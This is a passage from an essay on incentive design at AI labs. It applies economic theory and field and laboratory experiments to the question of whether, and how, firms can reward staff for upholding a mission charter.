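Equity works a little differently from the output bonus in this example. One engineer's ordinary work barely changes the value of a company with thousands of staff, so the shares an engineer already owns are a weak reward for daily output. They matter more in the rare decision that could change the whole valuation, such as whether to push for delaying a launch. Promotion, with the larger grant it brings, is probably the stronger daily incentive. On a ladder like OpenAI's, where the culture column counts towards the same promotion, larger grants raise both rewards together. The outcome then depends on whether the culture column has at least half the weight of the output columns. A separate mission bonus of fixed size would lose its effect as grants grew.

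### When nobody can measure the mission

The example assumes the firm can see mission care and pay for each unit of it. If it can't, b₂ is zero and the firm can influence mission care only through the output bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for this case. With the costs above and an employee who doesn't mind risk, that bonus equals the value to the firm of a unit of output minus half the value of a unit of mission care. If a unit of each is worth 1, the best output bonus is 0.5, and mission care falls to 0.33. If a unit of mission care is worth 2 instead, the best output bonus is zero.

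That formula applies only while the employee still puts some effort into the mission. If output is worth 3 and mission care 2, the firm does best to pay the full output bonus of 3 and accept getting no mission care. The best bonus depends heavily on how much the firm values care. Most of the benefit of a safe AI system goes to people outside the firm, so a lab that counted only its own gains could choose an output bonus that suited its shareholders but was far too high for everyone else.

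Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a job that is worthless unless the unmeasured task is done. The employer should then pay a fixed wage, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. They use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts seldom include incentives for finishing on time, although delays are common and commercial construction contracts often have such clauses. A homeowner can check the date much more easily than the quality of the work, so a contractor paid for speed would probably neglect quality. The argument holds only if people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for most professional staff.

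Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defend the organisations that Kerr criticised. They argue that many organisations have to pursue two contradictory goals and may be wise to reward one and only hope for the other. OpenAI's charter arguably sets two such goals, since it calls for both caution and a position at the cutting edge. In the worked example, though, it is sensible to only hope for mission effort while the output bonus is small. With a bonus of 0.5, the employee still gives the mission half the original effort, and with a bonus of 1, none.

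### Promises that no court will enforce

Where formulas can't measure good conduct, firms rely on a manager's opinion, which economists call subjective evaluation. A manager can notice things no formula covers, such as an engineer who fixed a flaw before anyone else knew about it. But employees can't prove to a court that they deserved a better rating. The firm's promise to pay for good conduct is therefore a relational contract, one that each side keeps only because it values future dealings with the other.

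Baker, Gibbons and Murphy worked out how large such a promise can be. In their model, a good result is worth 1 to the firm, which has promised the worker a bonus for it. The firm could refuse to pay once it has the result, but the worker would never trust it again. So the firm pays only if the bonus is no larger than the present value of the profits it would lose. With their illustrative numbers, a firm that discounts the future at 5% per period can credibly promise a bonus of 1, enough to produce the ideal level of effort. At 7% it can credibly promise at most about 0.89, and at 10% it can't credibly promise any bonus.

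Better outside offers have a similar effect, because the firm must pay the worker more and so has less profit to protect. On the same numbers, with a discount rate of 7%, raising the worker's outside wage from 0.02 to 0.03 leaves the firm unable to make any credible promise. This matters for AI labs, whose staff get very good offers from rivals. If the firm could still make a profit using only pay tied to measurable performance, the outside wage stops mattering, but the firm also loses less by breaking its word. Baker and colleagues show that sufficiently accurate performance measures can make every promise of subjective pay impossible to keep. Equity may do something similar at a lab. Engineers who had stopped trusting the culture ratings would still work hard for their shares, so the lab would lose little by rating them dishonestly.

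Promises also weaken when the relationship may end soon. A 4% chance that it ends after any given period, added to a discount rate of 5%, is enough to rule out every bonus in the example. This is a problem for a charter about AGI because, by the time the company had to keep its promise to assist a rival, AI might be about to take over most of the staff's work, and the company might expect to need their trust for only a little longer.

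A more basic difficulty in applying the model to a mission is that the bonus rewards work that makes the firm money, and the firm has a selfish reason to encourage such work. An engineer who stops a profitable launch costs the firm money, and paying a bonus for it would encourage others to do the same. The firm would need another reason to keep its promise to pay, such as wanting to retain people who joined for the mission.

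Subjective pay can work very well when the firm profits from the conduct it rewards. The best-known example is Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment. Workers there received about half their pay from piece rates and the rest from a year-end bonus based on a supervisor's rating of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. They were more than twice as productive as the industry average and earned about twice the average for manufacturing workers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the piece rates made the employment relationship so valuable that the company had good reason to honour the bonus. But cooperation and dependability increased Lincoln's profits, whereas adherence to a charter may reduce a lab's.

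A lab that grows to several thousand people will probably also find it harder to judge adherence than it did when its founders knew everyone. Baker and colleagues discuss a composite law firm, based on a business-school case, whose three founders knew every partner's work well enough to divide the profits at their discretion. As the firm grew, partners became unhappy with the subjective judgements of the committee that replaced the founders, and the firm turned to billable hours, fees and other countable measures.

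### Favourites

Even a firm that intends to keep its promise has to rely on supervisors who like some employees more than others. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, model a supervisor who wants a subordinate's pay to be higher or lower. The firm fines the supervisor when the rating differs from its own information. The supervisor distorts the rating in proportion to the strength of this preference and the amount of pay that depends on the rating, and distorts it less when the fine is larger. If a firm raises the pay that depends on the culture mark from $10,000 to $40,000 and keeps the same fine, the supervisor distorts the mark four times as much.

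A larger reward for adherence therefore makes the measure of adherence less accurate. Prendergast and Topel cite psychological research which found that supervisors are more likely to distort ratings when money is at stake. They also point out that supervisors enjoy the power to favour some employees and might accept lower salaries in return, so some favouritism could benefit a firm overall. This would do little for a mission, because the firm would save on salaries by accepting less accurate ratings.

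The fine works only if the firm has its own information. It often does for sales or code quality, but executives may know little about adherence to a charter beyond what the same managers tell them. Supervisors who expect the firm to check their ratings also tend to overrate weak staff and underrate strong ones. If nearly everyone gets a similar mark for culture, the mark has little effect on anyone's pay.

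### Yes men

An employee can have a reason to be dishonest even when the manager is completely fair. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that employees conform to their supervisors' opinions because of the way firms try to make them work hard. Suppose a firm wants an employee to investigate something but can't see how hard the employee works. The manager has some idea of the answer, and an employee who has investigated properly will usually come closer to the manager's view than one who has guessed. So the firm rewards agreement with the manager. This works until the employee finds out what the manager thinks, because repeating the manager's view is then easier than investigating.

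Grading people on adherence to a charter gives them a reason to say what they think their manager believes. An engineer might study a planned release and conclude that it probably breaks the charter. If the engineer has no idea what the manager thinks, honesty is the best strategy, because a competent manager would probably reach the same conclusion. But suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the manager considers the release acceptable, and a $20,000 raise depends on the manager finding the engineer's judgement sound. Calling the release acceptable is then worth $18,000 on average, compared with $2,000 for calling it a breach, so honesty costs the engineer $16,000.

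The grade can even silence someone who would otherwise have objected. Suppose objecting would cost the engineer $30,000 in share value, and doing the right thing is worth $40,000 to them. The engineer would object without the grade, but the grade raises the total cost of objecting to $46,000, so they say nothing. The manager then gives them a good mark for adherence, and the firm's records show close agreement among employees about what the charter requires. The firm loses the warning when its leaders are wrong, which is when the charter matters most.

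Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that employees stay honest, and that conformity is likely to make decision-making more centralised. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, found that competition for rank can also lead employees to make investment decisions that agree too closely with preconceived notions. A promotion ladder with few places at the top creates such competition, so a lab might have this problem even if it abolished the culture column.

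These are mathematical results about simplified firms, so they show how graded adherence could fail but not how often it does. *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (Prendergast, 1999) surveyed the evidence and found considerable support for the view that people respond to performance pay. It found less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts, and economists still knew little about incentives for workers whose output is hard to measure.

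### Paying less for output

Weakening the reward for output is the remedy that needs no grading. In the worked example, cutting the output bonus from 1 to zero restores mission care to 0.67 but reduces output effort from 2 to 0.67.

Holmstrom and Milgrom think that firms already mute employees' incentives when an important part of the job is hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest. Managers of very similar restaurants that the chains owned typically had no explicit incentive for either profit or sales. By their account, strong short-term incentives would have drawn the managers' attention away from the lasting value of the business, which is hard to measure.

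An AI lab that did the same on its own would lose some staff to better-paying rivals. It might still gain if the people who stayed were those who cared most about the mission, but it could also lose excellent engineers who cared about both the mission and pay.

Long vesting makes employees wait for the same amount of equity. An engineer who can sell next month gains from a launch that raises the share price now, even if the product causes a scandal two years later. One who must hold the shares for five years would bear part of the scandal's cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of ownership gives this some support, because in their model a worker who owns an asset has a reason to look after it and may even be too cautious with it.

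But long vesting protects the mission only from harms that eventually lower the share price. If a lab's product hurts people who can't sue and don't stop buying, the shares may never fall. Long vesting can also make dissent more expensive, because someone who resigns in protest may have to give up several years of unvested stock.

### Outside graders, rules and separate jobs

A firm that wants to grade adherence can use several evaluators. Baker and colleagues suggest this because an employee will find it harder to please all of them if their biases are unrelated. Universities use committees for tenure decisions partly for this reason, and keeping the evaluators' identities confidential makes them even harder to please. At an AI lab, however, the managers all own shares in the same company, so they could easily all be biased towards launching. Outside graders without shares in the lab would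 be more useful.

Using outside graders to check managers' marks can also distort those marks. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in the working-paper version of *Favoritism in Organizations*, warn that monitoring supervisors directly can create yes men. A manager who expects the firm to compare each mark with an outsider's has reason to guess what the outsider will say. To limit this, the manager and the outsider would have to record their judgements before seeing each other's. The outsider would also know less about each employee's daily work and might depend on the lab for fees and access.

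A firm can avoid some of this by setting rules for the process instead of scoring the person. It can require engineers to finish certain tests before a release and to record their objections, and require managers to answer in writing. An engineer who records a well-supported objection then meets the standard whether or not the manager agrees, so engineers have much less to gain from conforming.

Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers rely on rules restricting what workers may do when performance is hard to measure and reward. Many offices, for example, ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. Similarly, a lab can more easily forbid releases without a completed test than grade how much its engineers care about safety. Rigid bureaucratic rules may therefore be a sensible response to poor measurement.

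But people can follow a rule without caring about its purpose. An engineer can complete a required test carelessly, and if the firm paid for each objection, staff would have reason to file trivial ones. It is probably better to make these steps a condition of the job than to pay for each one. Prendergast and Topel accept that fixed procedures waste information, since a good supervisor's opinion would often be more accurate than a rule, but they think firms may still need such procedures to control favouritism.

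Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design also suggests putting the tasks that are hard to measure into separate jobs. A lab could give product engineers strong rewards for output, and employ reviewers who have the authority to stop a release and earn fixed salaries, with no output bonus to distract them. This works less well when speed and care are part of the same task, as they often are in writing code, because the engineer makes many choices that no reviewer sees. A reviewer who held shares in the lab would also still lose money by stopping a launch, so reviewers' pay would need to be separate too, perhaps along the lines of Altman's 2015 proposal to give researchers equity in Y Combinator.

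## How a mission can work through people's own motives

Bonuses, muted rewards and rules are all ways for an employer to give staff a reason to look after the mission. A rival view is that a charter does not need them, because it attracts people who already care about its purpose and influences the others once they join. Economists call people who value a mission for its own sake motivated agents.

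### Sharing a mission

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) studied public bureaucracies and nonprofits, whose staff often believe in the organisation's purpose. They argued that an employer can pay smaller bonuses to staff who share its mission, and that matching people to missions makes organisations more efficient.

Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, gives a simple version of the theory. A project either fails or succeeds, and success is worth 1 to the employer. The employee's effort, *e*, is the probability of success, and it costs the employee ½*ce*², where *c* measures how tiring the work is. The employer can't see effort, so it pays a bonus, *b*, for success. An employee who cares about the mission also gets satisfaction worth *θ* from a success, and so chooses effort of (*b* + *θ*)/*c*. A dollar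 of satisfaction therefore has the same effect as a dollar of bonus. Raising the bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less of the proceeds. If the employee has no better offer elsewhere, the most profitable bonus is

*b* = (1 − *θ*)/2

Suppose that *c* is 1 and a success is worth $100,000.

| Employee's satisfaction from success | Best bonus | Chance of success | Employer's average gain |
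|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50,000 | 50% | $25,000 |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | 70% | $49,000 |
| $100,000 | $0 | 100% | $100,000 |

Suppose one engineer gets $40,000 worth of satisfaction from successful work on clean energy, and another gets the same from successful work on medical software. If each works at the firm that suits the other, each succeeds half the time. If they swap jobs, each succeeds 70% of the time for a smaller bonus, although their motives haven't changed. This selection effect can be large.

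Competition for staff changes the result. Suppose the engineers could get jobs elsewhere worth $32,000 to them after allowing for the effort, and the employer pays no fixed wage. The employer must offer a bonus of $80,000 to an engineer who doesn't care about the mission and $40,000 to one who gets $40,000 of satisfaction from it. Both succeed 80% of the time, so the shared mission saves the employer money but produces no extra effort. Ghatak describes the employer as taxing away the employee's motivation. AI labs may well be in this position because they have to match rivals' offers.

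The theory also assumes that the employee's satisfaction comes from the same success that earns the employer money. An engineer who cares about safety might get as much satisfaction from stopping a launch as from completing one. In the earlier two-task example, satisfaction from mission care has the same effect as a mission bonus, so it has to be as large as the bonus would be. An output bonus of 10 would require extra satisfaction worth 5. Some people care that much, but a lab with thousands of staff probably can't fill every post with them.

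Besley and Ghatak note that matching can also entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation, since people who joined for one mission may oppose a new one. This is a problem for a bureaucracy that needs to modernise, but it could help a charter, because staff who joined OpenAI for its promise to assist a rival would be the most likely to object if the company dropped that promise.

### Becoming an insider

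A firm might also change what its staff want. *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2005) begins with the US military academy at West Point, where new cadets have their hair cut off and their clothes taken away on the first day, and must repeat a set greeting to an older cadet until they get it right. The academy wants them to think of themselves as officers above all else, so that they will feel bad if they fall short of what an officer should be.

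In Akerlof and Kranton's model, an employee is either an insider, who identifies with the firm and thinks people like them ought to work hard, or an outsider, who thinks people like them ought to do as little as possible. The employee's satisfaction is

*U* = ln *y* − *e* + *I* − *t*|*e*\* − *e*|

Here *y* is income, *e* is effort, *I* is the satisfaction of being an insider or an outsider, and *e*\* is the ideal effort for someone in that group. The last term is the discomfort of departing from that ideal, and *t* measures how strongly the employee feels it. The logarithm means that an extra dollar matters less to someone with a higher income.

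Suppose working hard lowers an employee's utility by 0.2 and raises the chance of a good result from 40% to 80%. An employee with neither identity will work hard only if pay after a good result is at least 65% higher than after a bad one. If *t* is 0.5, an insider who slacks loses 0.1, so a gap of 28% is enough. An outsider loses another 0.1 by working hard and needs a gap of 112%. The firm saves money on insiders because they accept lower pay overall and need less compensation for uncertain income. But Akerlof and Kranton note that if employees can choose among many levels of effort, a firm may find it worthwhile to give insiders larger bonuses.

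They expect firms to invest in identity where effort is hard to observe and matters most at a few critical moments. That describes a lab that relies on engineers to object to a dangerous launch. But the army has advantages that a lab lacks. Many recruits already want to be soldiers, and they live apart from civilians. Quitting is also hard for them, whereas an AI engineer usually has other offers.

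Another difficulty is that insiders in the model want what is good for the firm, which may conflict with its charter. An engineer who identifies with a lab may work all weekend to beat a competitor to a release and feel no discomfort about the charter. Identifying with the firm protects the mission only if employees think upholding the charter is part of being a good member of the organisation. OpenAI may have been trying to establish this belief when it expected its most senior staff to hold others to the charter.

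Close supervision can turn insiders into outsiders. Akerlof and Kranton argue that when supervisors report on workers, the workers come to see them as part of management and resent the monitoring. The two economists retell the story of a wire-factory worker whose supervisor refused to let him buy a new screwdriver to finish a job. He damaged equipment and hammered a spare part worth hundreds of dollars to pieces. Grading how well people have internalised a charter is a rather personal kind of supervision, and some engineers who believed in the charter may resent it. With looser supervision, workers identify with their own team and its standards, which could be higher than the company's on a safety team and lower on a product team.

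Firms also rely on existing staff to pass on their values to newcomers. Besley and Ghatak (2017) model this in *The Evolution of Motivation*, where motivated people become more common over time only if they end up better off than their selfish colleagues. Individual bonuses make that less likely, so limiting bonuses and building motivation reinforce each other. Motivation can last if it means caring about what the organisation achieves, but it eventually dies out if it means only caring less about money.

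Rapid hiring could disrupt this process by leaving too few longer-serving staff to teach new hires the company's values. At Anthropic, people hired since the end of 2024 outnumber earlier staff by more than four to one.

### When a mission bonus backfires

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain how a reward can crowd out the motivation of even a perfectly rational employee. An employer often knows more about a task than the employee does, so the employee looks for clues about the task in the pay on offer. In their example, Tom Sawyer convinces other boys that whitewashing a fence must be fun by making them pay him for the chance to do it.

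For example, suppose an engineer is considering writing safety reviews in the evenings, at a personal cost equivalent to $9,000 a year. The engineer would value the work at $16,000 if managers acted on the reviews and at $4,000 if they ignored them, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is $10,000, so the engineer volunteers. Then the lab offers $6,000 for the reviews. The engineer concludes that the lab would pay only for work that isn't worth volunteering for, so managers must be ignoring the reviews, and now values the work at $4,000. The payment brings the total to $10,000, so the engineer continues. A year later the lab drops the payment, and the engineer stops.

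In Bénabou and Tirole's model, too, a bonus increases effort while it lasts and reduces motivation afterwards. A $3,000 payment would have made the engineer stop immediately, but an employer who understood its staff wouldn't offer so little. Employees can also take a bonus as a sign of distrust, since an employer who expected them to do the work anyway would have less reason to pay extra.

The argument holds only if the employer knows something about the task or the employee that the employee doesn't, and is more inclined to offer the reward when that information is bad news. If everyone with the same job description gets the same terms, employees can infer little about themselves from a bonus. If a firm gives performance pay to managers it has just trusted with a new division, the pay is good news and should increase their confidence.

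A reward that the firm gives afterward, without having promised it, can strengthen motivation because the employee learns that the work mattered. An engineer who stops a launch and later gets an unexpected promotion may well conclude that the lab is serious about its charter. But if the lab does this often, staff will come to expect it.

Rewards can also reduce the credit people get for acting well. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole model people as doing good partly because they care about the cause, partly for material rewards, and partly to look principled and not greedy. Colleagues see the conduct but have to guess the motive. They will probably put it down to principle if an engineer reports a flaw when reporting earns nothing, but if reporting counts towards promotion, they can't tell whether the engineer acted on principle or for the reward.

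A simplified case of the model, with invented numbers, shows how much this can matter. Let *y* be the reward for each unit of good conduct, and suppose people differ as much in how they value money as in how much they care about the cause. Observers then attribute a share 1/(1 + *y*²) of the differences in conduct to principle. Suppose also that caring about the cause contributes 2 units of good conduct on average, money contributes *y*, and the wish to look principled contributes 4 times that share. The total is then 2 + *y* + 4/(1 + *y*²).

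| Reward *y* | Share credited to principle | Average good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 6% | 6.2 |

In this case, a moderate reward works less well than no reward, and only a large one works better. The reward also changes who behaves well, because it attracts people who care about money and puts off some who were acting on principle. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study in which paying blood donors attracted new donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free.

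The same reasoning applies to a person's opinion of themselves, because people remember what they did better than why they did it. Publicity has limits too, because praise loses some of its value once people suspect that others are acting for show. In one version of the model, making good conduct eight times as visible only doubles the benefit. If everyone at a lab knows that quoting the charter impresses the boss, colleagues learn little from hearing someone quote it.

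In the earlier calculation, a reward *r* that the firm pays with probability *q* adds *qr* to *m*, the employee's own motive. If offering the reward also reduces *m* by some amount *d*, it backfires when *d* is greater than *qr*. For example, a 50% chance of a $40,000 raise does harm if it reduces the employee's own motive by more than $20,000. Small rewards that managers seldom hand out are the most likely to backfire, at least with staff who care a good deal about their reputation or about being trusted. Where nobody will notice the conduct, *q* is zero, so the reward only reduces the employee's motivation. If the firm later abolishes the reward, the employee's own motive may not recover.

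But *d* could also be negative. Someone who joins a lab doubting that it takes its charter seriously might care more about the charter after seeing the lab promote a cautious engineer over a more productive one.

### What a charter costs a firm that doesn't mean it

Staff should draw that conclusion only if an insincere lab would have chosen not to make the same promotion. This requires the promotion to be a greater sacrifice for an insincere lab than for a sincere one. In an example from Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 paper, an employer pays a generous fixed wage, with no conditions attached, to show that it thinks highly of an employee. The wage is high enough to wipe out the profit from a weak employee, so only an employer who believes in the employee would offer it.

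A profit cap can show that a lab's owners are sincere about its mission, because it costs insincere owners more. Suppose the owners would gain $100 million by convincing recruits and partners of their sincerity, and a cap would send $200 million of their expected profits to a nonprofit. Insincere owners would refuse the cap because they would lose the full $200 million. If sincere owners valued each dollar the nonprofit received at 60 cents, the cap would cost them only $80 million, and they would accept it.

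But if the lab is unlikely to reach the cap, the expected transfer might be only $20 million, and insincere owners would accept it too. They would also accept a cap if they expected to remove it before it cost them anything. OpenAI set its first investors' cap high and said from the start that it might change the arrangement, so recruits in 2019 could reasonably have taken the caps as some, but not strong, evidence of sincerity.

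Ghatak describes a similar theory of nonprofits, in which a ban on distributing profits reassures customers who can't judge quality, because managers gain little by cutting corners. Managers can still take some of the surplus as higher salaries and perks. His list of the field's open questions includes how an organisation can credibly commit itself to a mission.

Outsiders can learn more about the employee than about the firm from below-market pay. Even an insincere firm would offer it to save money, but an engineer who turns down a better salary has shown that they want something else from the job. Accepting a lab's offer is still ambiguous evidence of motivation. If a lab offers $300,000, an engineer who could earn $500,000 elsewhere and values the mission at $150,000 will refuse, while one who could earn only $280,000 elsewhere and doesn't care about the mission will accept. Ghatak warns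 that choosing staff becomes tricky when both ability and motivation are hidden. A lab that pays top salaries avoids losing the first engineer but can no longer use low pay to screen for motivation.

Published words are the weakest signal, because any firm can write them. They can hurt the firm later if a regulator quotes them or if staff who took them seriously resign. A specific promise, such as OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival, is a stronger signal than a general one because outsiders would be more likely to notice a breach.

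### Telling the explanations apart

Staff at a firm with a charter may behave well because the firm pays them to, because it hired people who share the mission, or because it changed the people it hired. The table shows what to expect in each case, and what to expect if the reward crowded out people's own motives.

| | Reward works as a price | Matching | Identity | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
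| Who applies | People who expect good marks | People who share the mission, even for less pay | Much the same people as elsewhere | More people who want the money |
| Who leaves | People with better offers | Believers, if the firm abandons the mission | Outsiders first | People who dislike being graded |
| Conduct nobody sees | No better for the reward | About as good as visible conduct | About as good as visible conduct | Worse than before the reward |
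| After the reward ends | Back to the old level | Little change among those who stay | Little change | Below the old level |

Departures are the hardest of these to interpret. An employee who believes in the mission may resign because the firm has abandoned it, or may stay to resist the change. A large block of unvested equity also keeps employees from leaving, whether or not they believe in the mission.

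Matching and identity predict the same behaviour when no one is watching, so researchers can separate them only by controlling who works for which mission. If they assign people at random, matching should help only those who happen to get a mission they like, while identity should affect people more generally and grow stronger with time. A survey of people already in their jobs can't separate the two. In a 1991 US survey that Akerlof and Kranton analysed, 78% of employees agreed that their values were similar to their employer's. They point out that firms may have instilled those values, that workers may have chosen employers who shared them, or that people may have adopted their employer's values to feel better about working there.

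## Experiments with hired workers: missions, pay and honesty

In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) used the 2012 US presidential election to control who worked for which mission. They surveyed students at Middlebury College about their politics. About two weeks later they began bringing students into a laboratory, 207 in all, to address and stuff campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio. They assigned each student at random to the Obama or the Romney campaign. Everyone earned $20 for 15 minutes of work, and some students also earned 50 cents or a dollar for each finished letter. Beforehand, each student spent 15 minutes on unpaid letters for the college, which gave the economists a measure of how fast each one could work.

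| Average letters finished | $20 only | $20 plus a piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Working for the preferred party's candidate | 14.65 | 16.57 |
| Working for the other candidate | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Across both kinds of pay, students who agreed with the mission finished 72% more letters than those who didn't. Much of the gap came from refusals, as at least a quarter of the mismatched students finished no letters, compared with only one matched student. Among students who did some work, the matched ones finished 19% more.

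The 72% figure comes from comparing supporters with opponents, and few employers hire opponents. When Carpenter and Gong compared both groups with students who cared little about either candidate, a match raised output by about a quarter and a mismatch cut it by 43%. They chose an election partly because nobody would object to working for something like a cancer charity. A charter that promises AI for the benefit of humanity is closer to the cancer charity, so the increase of about a quarter is probably the better guide to what a lab gains from hiring believers. A lab could still create mismatches, for instance by putting an engineer who wants to slow down on a team racing to launch.

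The piece rate recovered more than two-thirds of the output lost to a bad match. At 50 cents a letter, each additional letter cost about $1.10 from mismatched students and about $4.30 from matched ones, because the matched students would have written most of their letters without the piece rate. This agrees with Besley and Ghatak's advice to pay smaller bonuses to staff who share the mission. Carpenter and Gong found no sign that the piece rate crowded out the matched students' motivation.

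The same result gives less reason to hope that staff will refuse work they think is wrong. Fifty cents a letter was enough to get many students to campaign for a candidate they opposed, and a dollar got no more work out of them. An engineer with doubts about a product may respond similarly to equity.

### Choosing the mission

These experiments more often use charities as the mission. In the first of three laboratory experiments in *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* (Cassar 2019), some people worked for a donation to a charity they had picked, some for a donation to a charity another participant had picked, and some for no donation. Both kinds of donation raised effort, and workers tried no harder for a charity they had picked than for one a stranger had picked. This need not contradict the election result, because most people approve of most charities, so a stranger's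 choice was hardly a mismatch.

Other participants in Cassar's experiment played the employer and set the piece rate. Those who didn't care about the cause took advantage of workers who did by offering them less. Those who cared strongly offered more, to make the donation larger. So a mission can replace some of a worker's pay, but who benefits depends on the employer. Staff who accept lower pay at a mission-driven firm can't easily tell which kind of employer they have.

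It is less clear whether high pay weakens workers' commitment to a mission. Gerhards (2013), in *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, ran an online experiment with employees of a humanitarian nonprofit. They chose more effort at any given piece rate when the project matched their mission, but high piece rates seemed to crowd out some of their motivation. Armoutihansen, Cassar and colleagues, in *Efficiency Wages with Motivated Agents*, studied generous wages instead of piece rates, in an experiment where the employer offered a wage and the worker then chose how much effort to give. When effort also produced a donation, workers gave more effort at every wage and responded just as strongly to a higher wage. If these results carry over, an AI lab's high salaries need not weaken its staff's commitment, though its performance-based pay might.

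In all these experiments, people got a mission whether they wanted one or not. Fehrler and Kosfeld (2014), in *Pro-social missions and worker motivation*, let participants in a laboratory labour market choose their job's mission, and were surprised that they worked no harder than a control group. So they ran a second experiment in which people could choose whether to take a job with their preferred mission. About a third took the mission job even when it was the more expensive option, and these people worked harder.

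*Mission, Motivation, and the Active Decision to Work for a Social Cause* reports a similar result from an experiment with 246 people hired for a short real job. The experiment randomly assigned some of them to a socially useful job or a commercial one, and the social purpose improved performance only among workers who already had a prosocial attitude. Workers who had chosen the social job outperformed those assigned to it by about half a standard deviation, enough to move an average worker to about the 69th percentile. Some of this gap must come from selection, and some could come from the act of choosing, since people may feel more responsible for a job they picked.

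A firm can select people this way before it hires anyone. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, economists set up their own company and recruited from more than 1,100 job seekers. They found strong evidence that advertising the work as socially oriented changed who came to work for them.

In Fehrler and Kosfeld's experiment, the third of workers who chose the mission job were the motivated ones, because taking it meant giving up pay and the others wouldn't do that. A lab that pays top salaries can't expect its mission to select for motivation in the same way.

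### Donations as an incentive

Anthropic's donation match has a rough counterpart in an experiment at the University of Southampton. For *Corporate Philanthropy and Productivity* (2014), Tonin and Vlassopoulos hired 320 students to type bibliographic records into a database from home, in four one-hour sessions within a week. The students earned £20 for the whole job plus 2.5p for each correct record. In the first session they entered 82 correct records on average. In the second and third sessions some of them also earned money for a charity of their choice, either a flat £10 or a rate of 5p, 10p or 15p per record.

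The donations raised productivity by 13%, and this hardly depended on the amount or on whether it was tied to output. The slower half of the students improved by 30%, while the faster half didn't respond. For comparison, raising a student's own pay rate from 2.5p to 7.5p increased correct records by 17%. The donations increased the number of correct records about as much as the total, so quality didn't fall.

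If the students had wanted the charity to get as much as possible, they should have worked harder for 15p than for 5p, but they did not. Tonin and Vlassopoulos suggest that the donation instead made them identify more with the job, which is close to Akerlof and Kranton's theory. A lab might therefore get as much additional effort from a modest match as from a generous one. If so, Anthropic's reported change from a 3-to-1 match to a 1-to-1 match would do little harm to motivation, although a donation of a few pence a record is very different from a grant of shares.

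The donations were an expensive way to buy output. Even at 5p a record, donations came to more than 40p for each additional record, while an ordinary record cost about 9p in pay. Tonin and Vlassopoulos point out that donations would lower an employer's labour costs per unit only if it had high fixed costs for each worker. A firm that matches donations probably needs another reason, such as recruitment or a wish to do good.

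In the last session, students in the donation groups could split pay of 10p a record between themselves and a charity, which received double whatever they gave up. About half gave something, and those who did gave 3.7p on average. They also worked harder than when Tonin and Vlassopoulos sent 10p a record to the charity. People may therefore respond better when they decide how much to give than when their employer decides for them, which counts in favour of voluntary equity pledges.

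### When workers suspect the motive

An experiment with an Italian pharmaceutical distributor had the opposite result. In *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, Cassar and Meier (2018) worked with the company to recruit 3,004 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where firms hire people for small online tasks. Each worker earned $1.50 for writing three advertising slogans, and the company then asked for at least three more.

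Cassar and Meier varied what the company offered besides the $1.50. The company gave some workers a 75-cent bonus, and for others it gave 75 cents to Doctors Without Borders. In some cases it paid only if the worker wrote the additional slogans, and in others it paid regardless. A control group got neither offer. The table shows how each offer changed the share of workers who wrote more than three slogans, compared with the control group.

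| Offer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Bonus only if the worker wrote three more | +23 |
| Bonus regardless | +9 |
| Donation only if the worker wrote three more | −12 |
| Donation regardless | −8 |

Both donations did worse than offering nothing. Cassar and Meier favour the explanation that workers judge why an employer is being generous. If a company gives to charity only when it gets more slogans, workers who notice that it is using the charity to get them have less reason to do it a favour.

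Workers were less satisfied with the conditional donation than with the unconditional one, and more of them never finished the job (about 13%, compared with 9%). Among people who seldom gave to charity or volunteered, the share who wrote more slogans fell by 11 percentage points when the donation was made conditional. People who did care about charity wanted the donation enough to outweigh their irritation.

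The evidence for suspicion is weaker than it may look in the table. Across all workers, the conditional donation did only 5 points worse than the unconditional one, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten. Cassar and Meier acknowledge that the larger gap between the donations and the control group could have a simpler cause, since workers who learned that the company had 75 cents to spare may have wished it had given them the money.

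Workers have responded better to other firms' giving. Burbano (2019) found in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* that, in experiments on two online labour platforms, a message about the employer's charitable giving made workers more willing to do additional work, especially those with a prosocial outlook. Cassar and Meier suggest that their result differs from most earlier ones because their workers dealt with a real company and didn't know they were in an experiment. That can't fully explain the difference, since Burbano's were also field experiments. Cassar and Meier's workers also wrote slogans, which was more interesting than the data entry and button-pressing in earlier studies, so charitable giving may have had less room to increase their motivation.

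Cassar and Meier also tried explaining the offers. Some workers with a conditional offer read that it was cheaper for the company than hiring someone else. Some with an unconditional offer read that the company was committed to being socially responsible, or employee-friendly if the offer was a bonus, even if that meant less profit. Neither explanation changed effort significantly. The workers seem to have paid more attention to what the company did than to its stated reasons, and employees may respond the same way when a lab explains why it grades them on its charter.

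Grading employees on a charter resembles the conditional donation, since in both cases the firm attaches a good cause to something it wants from staff. If Cassar and Meier are right, employees who don't care much about the cause will react worst to the grading, and they are the ones whose behaviour it is supposed to change.

### Good works, value statements and cheating

A charter is meant partly to get people to behave well when nobody is checking, not just to work harder. Experimenters have studied this by giving hired workers a chance to cheat.

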